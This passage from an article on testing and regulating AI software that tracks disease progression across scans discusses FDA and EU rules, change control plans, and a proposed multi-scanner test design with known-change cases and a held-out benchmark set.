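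The FDA's 2025 draft guidance distinguishes repeatability, which is precision under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is precision when the site, device or operator changes. For follow-up software, reproducibility includes the effect of a new scanner. The draft describes studies that measure both by testing the same patient repeatedly, and it recommends reporting accuracy separately for different equipment. Not every diagnostic device needs such a study, for instance when repeated use would expose patients to too much radiation. The draft was not yet final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

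A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future updates to an AI tool in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current final version of the guidance, the plan should describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

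The FDA's December 2024 version of this guidance lists support for new scanner makes or models as an example of a suitable change. A company that departs from its plan could face legal action, including seizure of the product. The guidance also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and how users will be told of an update. Hospitals would then know when to reprocess old scans.

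A change plan could still miss the problem that matters most in follow-up, which is a shift in measurements between software versions. Suppose a new version finds nodules as well as the old one but measures each of them 10% larger. It would pass a test of detection on single scans, yet it would add 10% false growth to every comparison with a result stored from the old version. The plan should therefore limit how far results may shift when both versions process the same scans.

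Rules for software that writes reports are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA asked for views on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency plans to draft guidance in the coming year, according to Taylor.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires devices that measure to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of accuracy. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but these don't yet apply to medical devices.

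The FDA documents recommend much of what a good test would need, and the European regulation sets general accuracy standards. Neither requires testing follow-up software on stable patients scanned on different machines.

### What a suitable test could contain

*Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, a study of brain-age software, provides a good model for such a test. Thirty people with the disease and 10 healthy people each had two scans on each of three machines, all within one day. The machines came from two manufacturers and had two field strengths. Each person's six scans make 15 possible pairs, 3 from the same machine and 12 from different ones. The 40 people therefore provide 120 same-machine pairs and 480 mixed pairs, and any progression reported in them is false because both scans were taken on the same day.

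Each person contributes 15 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the statistics have to allow for that. The sample is also only 40 people, so even if the software raised no false alarms in any of them, the true share of patients with a false alarm could still be as high as 9%.

The result should be a false-progression rate for each combination of machines, with refusals listed separately and a worst-case figure that includes them. Developers could use the same scans to test an update by processing one scan of each pair with the old version and the other with the new. They could also reverse the order of each pair, as in the swap test for chest X-ray models.

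The test also needs cases with known change, because a program that always reported "stable" would pass a test made up only of stable patients. These cases could be patients whose progression was later confirmed, or scans with simulated growth of a known size. The same threshold, set in advance, should apply to both groups, so that a developer can't choose a high one for the stable patients and a low one for the others.

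Patients should not have six CTs in a day to test software. Developers could instead combine artificial nodules of known size with several reconstructions of each patient's single scan, and add the few same-day scan pairs that researchers already have. The FDA notes that artificial objects are simplifications, and that tests using them may not fully reflect performance in patients.

Hospitals couldn't compare the results if every company tested its software on its own scans. In 2012, Vrenken and colleagues called for a standard set of multiple sclerosis scans with benchmark results. A shared set for follow-up software would need to include scans taken before and after a scanner change. Its organisers would have to keep part of the set secret so that developers couldn't train their software on it.
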